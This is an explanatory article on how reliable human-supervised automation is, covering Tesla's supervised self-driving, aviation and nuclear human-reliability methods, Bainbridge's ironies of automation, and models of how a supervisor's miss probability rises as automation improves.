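# How reliable automation is when a person supervises it and acts as backup

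## Background: people as the backup for automated systems

Much automation runs under human supervision. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course while two pilots monitor the instruments, and a control system runs a chemical plant while operators watch its displays. The engineers who build these machines know they will sometimes fail, but companies use them because someone is there to catch the failures. Safety then depends on how often the machine fails and how often the person doesn't correct the failure.

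An everyday example is a car that steers itself while the driver watches. Tesla sells such a system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes, makes turns and stops at traffic lights on city streets and highways. Tesla's owner's manual, in the chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, requires the driver to be fully attentive and ready to take over at all times. A cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes and hands, and the software switches off for the rest of the drive if the driver keeps ignoring warnings. The requirement still stands in late 2026, although in October Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

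Companies sell automation that needs supervision partly because it can be useful long before anyone would trust it alone. On its customer page for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla reports seven times fewer major and minor collisions with the system engaged than without it. That figure measures the software and the driver together, not how the software would perform without a driver. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives two other reasons to keep a person involved: automating the last few modes of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. People can also improvise. During the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the plant lost all power to its instruments and no written procedure applied, so the operators ran sensors off car batteries (Feary and Roth, 2014, *Some Challenges in the Design of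 Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*).

The person in the seat may still be unable to act as backup. Tesla has advertised its system with a film of a 93-year-old woman driving to see her family. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said that slow reactions or poor sight make older drivers "a poor backup for the software". Some drivers sleep at the wheel, and *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a US lawmaker's call for regulators to act on misuse of Tesla's systems.

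### Failures, announced and silent

An *automation failure* is any behaviour of the automated system that would lead to harm or a wrong result if nobody stepped in, even if nothing has broken. Feary and Roth cite Boeing's figures for 75 fatal accidents of commercial jets between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems were working as designed. Similarly, a car that hands back the steering in the middle of a bend may be working as its engineers intended, but it will leave the road if the driver does nothing.

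The *supervisor* is the person who watches the automation, or responds when it signals for help, and is responsible for correcting its failures. *Mitigation* means that the supervisor notices a failure, understands it and responds correctly in time to prevent harm.

In an *announced failure*, the automation detects a problem and reports it. For example, when Tesla's software can no longer steer, a chime sounds and the display shows a message that self-driving is aborting. The manual tells the driver to take the wheel immediately. Other failures are *silent*. The same manual warns that in rare cases the car may not slow down or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light. If the software has failed to register a red light, it has no detected fault to report, and the driver learns of the failure by looking at the road.

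US regulators are investigating such failures. According to Osmonbekov, their inquiry into Tesla began with six reports of cars that ran a red light with the system engaged and hit other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. The investigators want to find out, among other things, whether the drivers had any warning or enough time to respond.

A failure can be silent even when the supervisor knows that something is wrong. In February 2009 a Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground. According to Feary and Roth, the crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the bad readings were also going to the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust and was now providing too little. The cockpit display used the same label for the autothrottle's actual mode and the mode the crew expected. The pilots had selected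 a speed of 144 knots, but the aircraft slowed to 107, too slow to stay in the air, and nine people died.

### Three jobs for the supervisor

"Supervision" covers several quite different jobs. In *continuous watching*, the supervisor follows what the machine is doing the whole time and decides alone when to step in. The Tesla driver's job is of this kind and falls under Level 2 of the standard classification of driving automation, which was drawn up by the engineering body SAE. At that level the driver must "constantly supervise" the features, according to the version reproduced in PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, labels Level 2 "You Drive, You Monitor" and says that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

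Supervising a reliable machine is dull, and even people who know the machine well can lose attention. In 2016 Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and wrote in an email that he had missed exits because he was immersed in messages and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the email. He wrote it in the weeks before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in which the driver had been watching a film.

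Another job is to take over on request. At SAE's Level 3, the system drives and the person may attend to other things, but must drive when the system requests it. NHTSA notes that such cars are not widely available. As at Level 2, somebody sits behind the wheel and sometimes has to use it, but a person who only responds to requests can rescue only the failures that the system announces. If the car misjudges a junction without detecting its mistake, it makes no request, and the person may well not be watching the road.

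The third job is *approving or checking outputs*. The machine produces something, such as a diagnosis or a set of accounts, and a person accepts, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. The checker often has more time than a driver does, but the job is hard because it requires some way of knowing the right answer independently of the machine. Kahn and colleagues use the term *automation bias* for over-reliance on an automated system. They divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's wrong directions. Checkers are mainly exposed to errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People kept accepting the system's figures despite substantial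 evidence against them, even though that meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

Many real roles combine these jobs. The Tesla driver has to watch the road and also respond to the chime. This is risky because a driver who has come to rely on the chime waits for it instead of watching the road, which the car still needs someone to do.

### Rates, conditional probabilities and independence

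One way to compare supervised systems is by *rate*, the number of events divided by the exposure that produced them, usually measured in hours, miles or cases. Osmonbekov reports 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin, or about one every 57,000 miles. This rate measures crashes rather than automation failures, because a failure that a person corrected in time would not be counted.

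Aviation works with much lower rates. In the scale for US airspace that Feary and Roth reproduce, an event is "frequent" if it happens at least once in a thousand operating hours and "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a billion. A person who supervises an automated car for an hour a day would see a failure about every two years and nine months if the car failed once in a thousand hours, and about every twenty-seven years if it failed once in ten thousand.

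A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. To find it, one counts only the cases in which the second event happened. The most important one here is the *miss probability*, the chance that the supervisor does not mitigate an automation failure when one occurs. If a car's software fails 100 times and drivers mitigate 95 of those failures, the miss probability is 5 in 100, or 0.05. This calculation excludes the hours without a failure, when an inattentive driver is as safe as an attentive one. Engineers make estimates of this kind using human reliability analysis, which Feary and Roth describe as including the likelihood that a person will take recovery action.

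Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a house has two smoke detectors, and each stays silent in 1 fire out of 100. In 10,000 fires, the first detector will be silent in about 100. If the detectors are independent, the second is as reliable in those 100 fires as in any others, so it stays silent in about 1 of them. The chance that both fail is therefore 1 in 10,000, or 1/100 × 1/100. Cheap, mediocre safeguards can combine into a very good one if they are independent, which is much of the appeal of having a backup.

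If both detectors were on the same electrical circuit, power cuts might cause half of each detector's failures. The first would still fail in 100 of 10,000 fires, but in 50 of those the power would be out and the second would fail too. Both would then fail in about 50 fires instead of 1, even though each detector alone is as reliable as before. The probability that two safeguards both fail is always the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. An engineer who tests the second safeguard separately and uses that result in the calculation is assuming that the two fail independently.

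The simplest model of a supervised system multiplies the automation's failure rate by the probability that the person misses a failure. This assumes that the machine and the person fail independently. As with two smoke detectors, a single cause can make both fail. For example, low sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver. A driver might also become less attentive because the automation has worked well for a long time, which does not happen between smoke detectors.

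### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry that automation leaves people with the work they do worst predates self-driving cars. Its classic statement is Bainbridge's short 1983 paper on process plants, which also includes some examples from the flight deck. She described an irony, meaning a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, she argued, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Citing vigilance studies going back to 1950, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, but someone must then notice if the alarm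 stops working. She also argued that operators will not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and he takes control when something unusual is wrong and the plant needs more skill than average. Checking the computer's decisions is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" if the computer is used because human judgement was not good enough. The operator can at most decide whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper and did not estimate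 how much worse people get as failures become rarer. Her argument draws on other people's findings, and she hedges a good part of it with "may".

Later writers have mostly agreed with her. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, accident investigator Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016 and judged the ironies still unresolved. His strongest evidence is three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 (the one at Amsterdam) and 2013. In each, the pilots relied on the automation to maintain their speed and did not notice that it had stopped doing so. Because commercial aviation studies its accidents closely, identical errors should not recur over three decades. Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, likewise found that the ironies remained even though technology had become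 faster and more reliable. More recently, a blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, has applied her paper to office work that AI agents do while a human operator monitors them.

Strauch acknowledges that accidents have become rarer. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote, but by the time Strauch wrote, the last fatal one involving a jet airliner had been four years earlier. He credits better equipment and training, among other things. People may well have become worse at recovering from failures, while failures became so much rarer that accidents still declined. Accident counts alone cannot separate these two effects.

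Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as components at all. In their view, the variability that engineers try to train or design out of operators is what makes most systems work, because it lets operators handle situations the designer didn't anticipate. This objection applies to any calculation that gives the supervisor a single miss probability, as if it were a property of a part. The number may still be useful, but it describes a person doing a particular job with a particular machine, and it can change if the machine changes.

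Strauch quotes the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, who warns that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be able to take over when needed. She calls this the automation conundrum. It doesn't specify how strong the effect is, which determines how much safety improves when automation becomes more reliable. If a car's automation fails one-tenth as often and the driver still misses one failure in twenty, the supervised system is ten times safer. But if the driver now misses one in two, it is no safer, because the number of missed failures stays the same.

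## The product formula and the figures put into it

The difference between missing one failure in twenty and missing one in two can be put into a short formula. Suppose a fleet of supervised cars drives for T hours. In that time the automation fails N times, and K of those failures get past the drivers. The automation failure rate, λ, is N/T. The miss probability, m, is K/N, the share of failures that nobody mitigated. The combined failure rate, F, counts only the failures that get past both machine and person, so it is K/T. Since K/T = N/T × K/N,

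F = λ × m.

If the cars drive 100,000 hours and the automation fails 200 times, λ is 2 per thousand hours. If the drivers fail to mitigate 10 of the 200, m is 0.05 and F is 1 per 10,000 hours.

The derivation does not require the machine and the person to fail independently, because K already includes misses with a shared cause, such as low sun. The formula is exact as long as m is calculated from the failures that actually happened. It is also not much use, because anyone who knows K and T can calculate F directly.

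The formula becomes useful, and open to error, when λ and m come from different places. A company might measure λ on the road and m in a simulator, where drivers expect trouble. Multiplying the two assumes that drivers would miss the same share of real failures. A company might also measure m with this year's software and use it to predict the safety of next year's. If the new software changes the failure rate from λ₁ to λ₂ and the miss probability from m₁ to m₂, then

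F₂/F₁ = (λ₂/λ₁) × (m₂/m₁).

Software that fails a tenth as often makes the car ten times safer only if the last ratio is 1. The ratio could be higher even if drivers stay as attentive as before, because the update may mainly have removed failures that were easy to spot.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the product to self-driving test cars with safety drivers, trained people who supervise the car. They treat car and driver as one system, whose total failure rate includes the product of the car's failure rate and the rate at which the driver fails to mitigate those failures. They want developers to show that the driver is alert, able to respond in time and manages failures adequately, and that the car's pattern of failures is one a person can supervise. They include the last requirement because they think supervision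 gets harder as the car improves, so they do not treat m as a constant.

### Harm that the supervisor causes

The word "includes" leaves room for another term. A driver may brake hard for a shadow that the car had rightly ignored, and the car behind may run into him. The automation did not fail, so λ × m leaves this crash out. If h is the rate at which supervisors cause harm by intervening when the automation would have coped, the formula becomes

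F = λ × m + h.

A wrong response to a real failure belongs in m, because the failure was there and the supervisor did not put it right.

An invented example shows why h matters. Suppose a car's automation fails 100 times in 100,000 hours and the driver misses 5 of those failures, causing 5 crashes. He also intervenes needlessly once every 50 hours, and one in a thousand of those interventions causes a crash, which adds 2 more for a total of 7. If the software failed a tenth as often and m stayed the same, the total would be 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The car would be less than three times safer, even though the driver was just as good at catching failures. In practice h would probably fall too, since people who trust a car interfere with it less.

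With the extra term, the supervisor makes the car safer only if λ × (1 − m) is greater than h, because the rate of harm would be λ without him and is λ × m + h with him. In the example, he stops helping once the automation fails less often than about once in 47,500 hours, assuming needless interventions stay as frequent.

### Three ways to miss a failure

The supervisor can fail to notice that something is wrong. He can notice it but misjudge what it is, as the crew at Amsterdam did with their faulty altimeter. Or he can understand the problem and then respond wrongly or too late. Each step only matters if the earlier ones succeeded, so the probability of a rescue is a product of conditional probabilities:

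1 − m = (1 − n) × (1 − j) × (1 − r),

where n is the probability of not noticing, j the probability of misjudging a failure that he has noticed, and r the probability of responding wrongly or late to one that he has understood.

If n = 0.10, j = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the supervisor does not notice 100 of every 1,000 failures. He misjudges 45 of the remaining 900, and responds wrongly or too late to 171 of the 855 he understands. In all he misses 316, so m is about 0.32. A perfect alarm would reduce n to zero, but m would still be 0.24, because most of the misses in this example come from the response. If r were 0.02 instead, the same alarm would cut m by more than half, from 0.16 to 0.07.

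Risk analysts in the US nuclear industry use a similar division. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) splits a human failure into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from gathering information to deciding what to do, and action covers carrying out the decision. If D and A are the error probabilities for diagnosis and action, the combined probability is D + A − D × A, where the subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both go wrong. The starting value for A is 0.001, based on simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to include diagnosis unless they can justify leaving it out. Operators rarely act without first having to work out what is happening, so a low error rate for pressing the right button is a poor estimate of m.

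### A version for AI systems

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes a similar product for AI systems that make decisions with serious consequences, such as approving loans or trading shares. The expected loss is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average loss when harm occurs. The middle factor corresponds to m. The level of automation runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if the system decides without a person's approval, if people have less power to override it, or if they are slower to detect its failures. Whichever of these three is worst sets the level.

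They prove that if every faulty output that takes effect does harm, the middle factor equals the probability that a faulty output takes effect. The result is useful because an organisation can observe and control what takes effect. It can require a clinician to confirm each recommendation, for example, or measure how long it takes to shut a system down.

Srivastava and Sah's worked example is a lender that processes 1,000 applications a month with an AI system that fails on 3% of them. If the system runs almost unsupervised, 85% of the failures go through, which makes 25.5 harmful decisions a month. If people review all approvals above $10,000, only 15% go through, or 4.5 a month. If each harmful decision loses $50,000, the review cuts the monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. The example is only arithmetic, because they made up the 85% and the 15%, and they leave testing the framework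 on real data to future work.

The proof of the product formula assumes that harm never occurs without a system failure, which sets h to zero, and that the failure probability does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah discuss how the second assumption could be wrong, for instance if a company tests a system more rigorously because it will run with little oversight. But they also treat the two factors as separate targets for investment, which leaves out the effect that matters most for supervision. A more reliable system might make the middle factor worse at the same level of automation, because reviewers who rarely find errors check less carefully.

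Their equation also doesn't support their advice to move money from improving the model to improving oversight when a large share of failures turns into harm. Reducing one factor by a fixed amount saves more when the other factor is large. In the loan example, lowering the failure probability from 3% to 2% saves $425 per application, while lowering the share that goes through from 85% to 84% saves $15. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the first change removes a third of all failures and the second hardly alters the share that goes through. Halving either factor halves the loss, so the sensible choice depends on which is cheaper to halve.

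### Controllability in cars

Measuring m requires a record of failures, including those that somebody caught in time. The designers of a new system have no such record, so they take a figure for m from a standard or handbook, or use their judgement. None of the methods described below has a formula in which m rises as the automation fails less often, although the nuclear methods give analysts some room to adjust for this effect.

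Carmakers use ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, to rate each hazard on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The last rating is called *controllability*. Class C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 that 90% to 99% could, and C3 that fewer than 90% could. If these are read as miss probabilities, they are at most 0.01, between 0.01 and 0.1, and above 0.1, although the percentages are shares of drivers, not shares of failures.

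The three ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the component, on a scale from A to D. For the most severe hazards in the most common situations, C3 requires level D, C2 requires C and C1 requires B. Overestimating the driver therefore permits a less dependable component, so a mistake about m can also raise λ.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, point out that controllability assumes a competent driver who is there to react. They list things carmakers have tacitly relied on drivers to do, such as pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, and stopping by starlight when the headlights go out at speed. Safety arguments for driver-assistance systems likewise rely on the driver to correct the system's own malfunctions in time. A driver who is already steering is more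 likely to manage this than one who has watched the car steer itself for an hour. If good automation makes drivers inattentive, a C2 hazard could become a C3 hazard. An engineer could allow for this when choosing the class, but the class does not depend on the component's failure rate.

### Alarm response in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries use a rounder number in *layer of protection analysis*. Engineers start with how often a dangerous event begins, such as when a level controller fails and lets a tank overfill. They multiply this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when it is needed. One safeguard may be an operator who hears an alarm and closes a valve. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the usual assumed probability that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system.

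IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, leads to the same number. According to a presentation by the regulator's laboratory (HSL, 2016), the standard lets a plant's basic control system reduce risk by a factor of less than 10. Operators' actions count as part of that system, so their m cannot be below 0.1. The laboratory adds that the standard gives little or no help on including human factors in the analysis.

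Suppose the level controller fails once in ten years. With m at 0.1, the tank overflows once in a hundred years. If the company buys a controller that fails once in a hundred years, the same calculation gives one overflow in a thousand years. Most operators will now spend a whole career without hearing that alarm for a real overfill, but the calculation still uses 0.1. That may be reasonable, because the alarm alerts the operator and companies can drill the response. Analysts also account for one obvious common cause by giving the operator no credit when the failed sensor is the one that feeds the alarm, because the alarm will not sound.

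Still, 0.1 is a convention that not every company follows. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies allow no credit for alarms, while others let them reduce risk by a factor of up to 100. This means m can be 1 at one company and as low as 0.01 at another, so two analysts could estimate overflow rates for the same tank that differ by a factor of 100. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether 0.1 is justified in a particular case. The analyst estimates how long the operator needs to decide and to act, and adjusts for conditions that affect performance. The tool does not cover the further step to 0.01.

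### Dependence in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry's classic method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), treats the second person's error as a conditional probability from the start. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, begin with the probability p that someone gets a task wrong when nothing else influences it. If the task before it has already gone wrong, the probability rises to

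p + d × (1 − p),

where d expresses how strongly the second task depends on the first. It is 0 for no dependence, 0.05 for low, about 0.15 for moderate, 0.5 for high and 1 for complete dependence. A person who would normally make an error with probability 0.003 makes one with probability 0.053 under low dependence, and 0.50 under high dependence.

They illustrate the levels with a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds a column of figures again in the same direction, dependence is high, and he will probably repeat his mistake. If he adds it in the opposite direction, dependence is low, though not zero, because he may again read a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day and starts over, his arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again, however long he waits.

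Ignoring dependence can change the result enormously. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, three tasks have error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the tasks are treated as independent, the probability that all three go wrong is 1.5 in 100 million, which Swain and Guttmann consider unbelievable for most human activities. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the probability is about 3 in 100,000, nearly two thousand times higher.

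Swain and Guttmann chose the values of d because the results looked realistic, rather than by measurement, and called them interim. They had earlier tried steps of roughly 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but dropped them because the jump from no dependence to low dependence was much too large.

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) applies the method to a control room after a small leak of reactor coolant. One operator works at the panels while a fully qualified backup in the same room is on the telephone, directing a junior colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain judge that the backup will catch the first operator's errors only about half the time. The first operator forgets a given step with probability 0.02, and the backup's check lowers the chance that the step is missed to 0.0102.

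These are people checking people, but the same reasoning applies to a person checking a machine. The supervisor's m would then depend on his own error probability and on how much he relies on the machine, but not on how often the machine fails. In the formula, checking is equally good whether the colleague being checked errs once in a hundred tasks or once in ten thousand.

An analyst can get around this by choosing a higher level of dependence. Whaley and colleagues attribute dependence to a shared mindset, a wrong picture of the situation that carries over from one action to the next. They consider dependence likely when a second checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts him, and works without a form. A supervisor who has come to trust a reliable machine is in much the same position. Whaley and colleagues also list boredom among the conditions that can raise the error probability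 itself. But the analyst has to decide how much to add without using a measured failure rate.

A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaces the general levels with more specific questions. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) ask how the first human failure changes the circumstances of the next action. That failure may, for example, leave less time or use up staff that the next action needs. The analyst then recalculates the probability of the second error under the changed circumstances. This makes the reasons for a high m easier to see and dispute. But the method starts from a failure that has just happened, and the guidance does not cover the complacency that comes from the long run of successes before it.

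Researchers have begun to apply these nuclear methods to self-driving cars. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) lists factors that could influence the people who assist driverless vehicles from a control room, including their trust in the system. It also proposes rating the maturity of the driving software by its testing and its exposure to varied conditions. Such a rating could in principle help estimate the operator's m, but the paper uses it to describe the software's own performance.

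Human reliability analysts also set a lower limit on m. Whaley and colleagues expect error probabilities in an unfolding accident to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001, and suggest never going below 0.00001, because very small figures leave out unlikely events that matter at that scale. For example, men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who claims an error probability of one in a million has left out the chance that the operator dies.

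### Reaction times in aircraft certification

In aircraft certification, the assumption about the person is often a response time. The manufacturer assumes that pilots will recognise a malfunction and respond within a few seconds, and shows that the aircraft stays controllable for that long. This amounts to setting m close to zero for any malfunction that gives the pilots that much time.

Boeing relied on such an assumption for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from one sensor led the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its 2020 final report, the US House transportation committee criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and Boeing had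 recorded the outcome as catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board had already examined the assumption in 2019. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in the simulator, it made MCAS push the nose down but did not reproduce the sensor fault behind it. This was an easier failure than the one the crews faced in the real flights, where the same fault also set off several other warnings that they had to make sense of while the nose kept dropping. The Board recommended that manufacturers account for the combined effect of all such alerts when they assume how pilots will respond.

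## When better automation stops lowering total risk

A refinery engineer can use the same value of m, the probability that the human backup misses a failure, no matter how rarely the equipment fails. Koopman and Osyk expect m to rise as a self-driving test car improves, and they describe a stage at which this increase could make the whole test more dangerous.

### Five regions of supervisability

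They divide the car's development into five regions, according to how often the software fails and how well a person can supervise it.

In the first region, the software fails constantly and dangerously. A driver stays alert when the car starts to leave the road every few seconds, but he should stop the test and send the car back to its developers. Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would take such a car onto public roads.

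In the second case, the car fails fairly often but drives acceptably most of the time. The driver expects a failure within the next few seconds or minutes, so he will probably stay attentive. The main risks are that he chooses or carries out the wrong response, or that he eventually gets tired.

In the third, failures become infrequent, but the car still fails too often to be safe alone. Because failures are too rare to keep the driver engaged, the driver may lose track of what is happening around the car, and then respond late or wrongly. This is the "valley of degraded supervision", which Koopman and Osyk consider the most dangerous region for road testing.

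In the fourth, failures are very rare and the car detects most of them itself. Even a rather disengaged driver may now be an adequate backup, as long as the car detects a risky situation early enough for him to take over safely. Level 3 cars are supposed to work roughly this way.

In the fifth region, the car essentially never fails, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong. He has the same tasks as in the fourth region, but nobody expects him to perform them, so it is hard to judge how well he would.

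The supervisor probably becomes less reliable from the first region through the last. Total risk falls again in the last region only because so few failures remain. The valley is a dip in safety, so it would be a peak on a graph of F.

Koopman and Osyk illustrate the idea with two hypothetical curves, one for a car that is easier to supervise and one for a car that is harder. On the lower curve, the test car with its safety driver becomes less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. Koopman and Osyk give no failure rates for the regions, so a developer cannot look up which one a car is in. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) still repeats, as an established finding, that human ability varies non-linearly with the failure rate.

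They conclude that supervision must become stricter as a test car matures, even though better software makes it tempting to relax. They expect developers to need more effort to keep drivers vigilant and trained as the car goes from immature to moderately mature, and less only when the car alone is about as safe as a human driver. According to the website Visual Expert, Uber instead reduced the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one, despite warnings from some employees.

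In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman applies the same reasoning to cars that people can buy. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will probably not trust it and will be ready to brake at every sign. If it has stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row, its driver is unlikely to be ready when it runs the thousandth. Koopman also expects drivers to learn which functions they can trust. If a car handles traffic lights well but handles stop signs poorly, its driver will watch for stop signs and relax about the lights. The same car can then be in the valley for failures at traffic lights and well short of it for failures at stop signs.

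The stop-sign example explains well why m rises, but it doesn't show that total risk rises. The worse car fails 500 times as often as the better one. Even if the driver of the better car misses every failure, he runs only one stop sign in a thousand. To match that, the driver of the worse car could miss only one in 500 of its failures.

### How fast the miss probability has to rise

Better automation lowers F as long as m rises by a smaller factor than λ falls. If failures become half as frequent, for example, m must less than double. One way to express this is to assume that m is proportional to 1/λ raised to the power a, where a is the *response exponent*. If λ₀ and m₀ are the starting values, then

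m = m₀ × (λ₀/λ)^a,

and multiplying by λ gives

F = λ₀ × m₀ × (λ/λ₀)^(1 − a).

If a = 0, the supervisor always misses the same share of failures, and F falls as fast as λ. If a is between 0 and 1, F falls more slowly than λ. For example, with a = 0.5, the automation must fail a hundred times less often to make the whole system ten times safer. If a = 1, the share of failures missed rises by the same factor as λ falls, so F stays the same. This happens with the driver who misses one failure in twenty, and then one in two after failures become ten times rarer. A simple model in which supervisors treat attention as a burden also gives a = 1. If a is above 1, F rises as the automation improves.

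The rise cannot go on forever, because m is a probability and cannot exceed 1. F therefore cannot exceed λ unless the supervisor causes failures that the automation would have avoided. Once λ falls below the original value of F, the system must be safer than at the start, however inattentive the supervisor has become.

This guarantee applies only once the software has improved by a factor of 1/m₀, where m₀ is the share of failures the driver originally missed. If he missed one in twenty, the software has to become 20 times better. If he missed one in a thousand, it has to become 1,000 times better. Complacency can therefore raise risk the most in a system that started with an excellent supervisor, and such a system may also need the most improvement before its total risk falls below where it started.

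### An invented example

Suppose a car's automation fails once every 100 hours and the driver misses 2% of the failures. Then λ = 0.01 per hour, m = 0.02 and F = 0.0002 per hour, which is one missed failure every 5,000 hours. The developers then cut the automation's failure rate by a factor of 100, to λ = 0.0001 per hour.

With a = 0, m stays at 0.02 and F falls to 0.000002. With a = 0.5, m rises tenfold to 0.2, so F falls only to 0.00002. This is a tenth of its starting value, but ten times what the developers would predict if they assumed a constant m.

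With a = 1.5, F rises at first. When λ has fallen about 13.6-fold, to 0.00074, m reaches 1 and the driver misses everything. F is then also about 0.00074, 3.7 times its starting value. After that, F falls in proportion to λ because m cannot rise any further. F returns to its starting value of 0.0002 when the software is 50 times better than at the start, and reaches 0.0001 when the software is 100 times better.

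The table gives the number of missed failures per million hours for each exponent.

| Improvement in the automation | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 times | 20 | 63 | 200 | 632 |
| 13.6 times | 15 | 54 | 200 | 737 |
| 50 times | 4 | 28 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 times | 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 0.2 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |

A company could easily miss a valley like the one in the last column if it measured F only at the start and after the hundredfold improvement. It would find that the risk had halved, calculate an average exponent of about 0.85, and conclude that better software had helped all along, although its cars were more dangerous than the original ones for much of that time.

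The formula also assumes that m adjusts immediately, but drivers need time to learn that an update has made the car more reliable. F might fall just after the release, while drivers are still wary, and rise over the following months.

### Why declining attention does not prove a valley

F has a valley only if, over some range of failure rates, m rises by a larger factor than λ falls. A non-linear relationship between m and λ doesn't guarantee this. With a = 0.5, for example, the graph of m against λ is curved, but F keeps falling as λ falls.

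The exponent can also change as the automation improves. The miss probability m might stay low while failures are common, climb steeply as the driver loses interest, and then level off near 1. F would then fall, rise and fall again, as on the lower of Koopman and Osyk's curves. But if the climb were gentler, m could follow the same general pattern without F ever rising. Koopman and Osyk give good reasons to expect a climb, but they don't estimate how steep it is.

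Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a worker who has limited hours to review an AI system's output. The AI fails on a project with probability λ, and a worker who reviews the project for t units of time misses an error with probability e^(−t). Longer reviews leave time for fewer projects, so he chooses the t that gives the most successful projects. As the AI gets better, he spends less time on each review.

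Qi and Wang prove that improving the AI still never reduces the number of successful projects if the worker judges its ability correctly or underrates it, though he gains less from the improvement if he underrates it. But if he overrates the AI by enough, he cuts his reviews so much that a better AI leads to fewer successes over some range. He can even achieve less than he would without any AI.

The failure rate per project behaves differently. If the worker judges the AI correctly and still does some reviewing, the model's equation for the best review time implies that a project fails with probability

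1/(t + t₀ + 1),

where t₀ is the fixed time needed to set up a project. As t shrinks, this probability rises. Once the AI is so good that the worker stops reviewing altogether, the failure rate is simply λ, and further improvements lower it.

Suppose a worker takes one unit of time to set up each project. With a useless AI, he then spends about 1.15 more units on each project, and 32% of projects fail. When the AI succeeds half the time, he stops reviewing its work and the failure rate rises to 50%. But each project now takes him 1 unit of time instead of 2.15, so his successes per unit of time rise by more than half, from 0.32 to 0.5.

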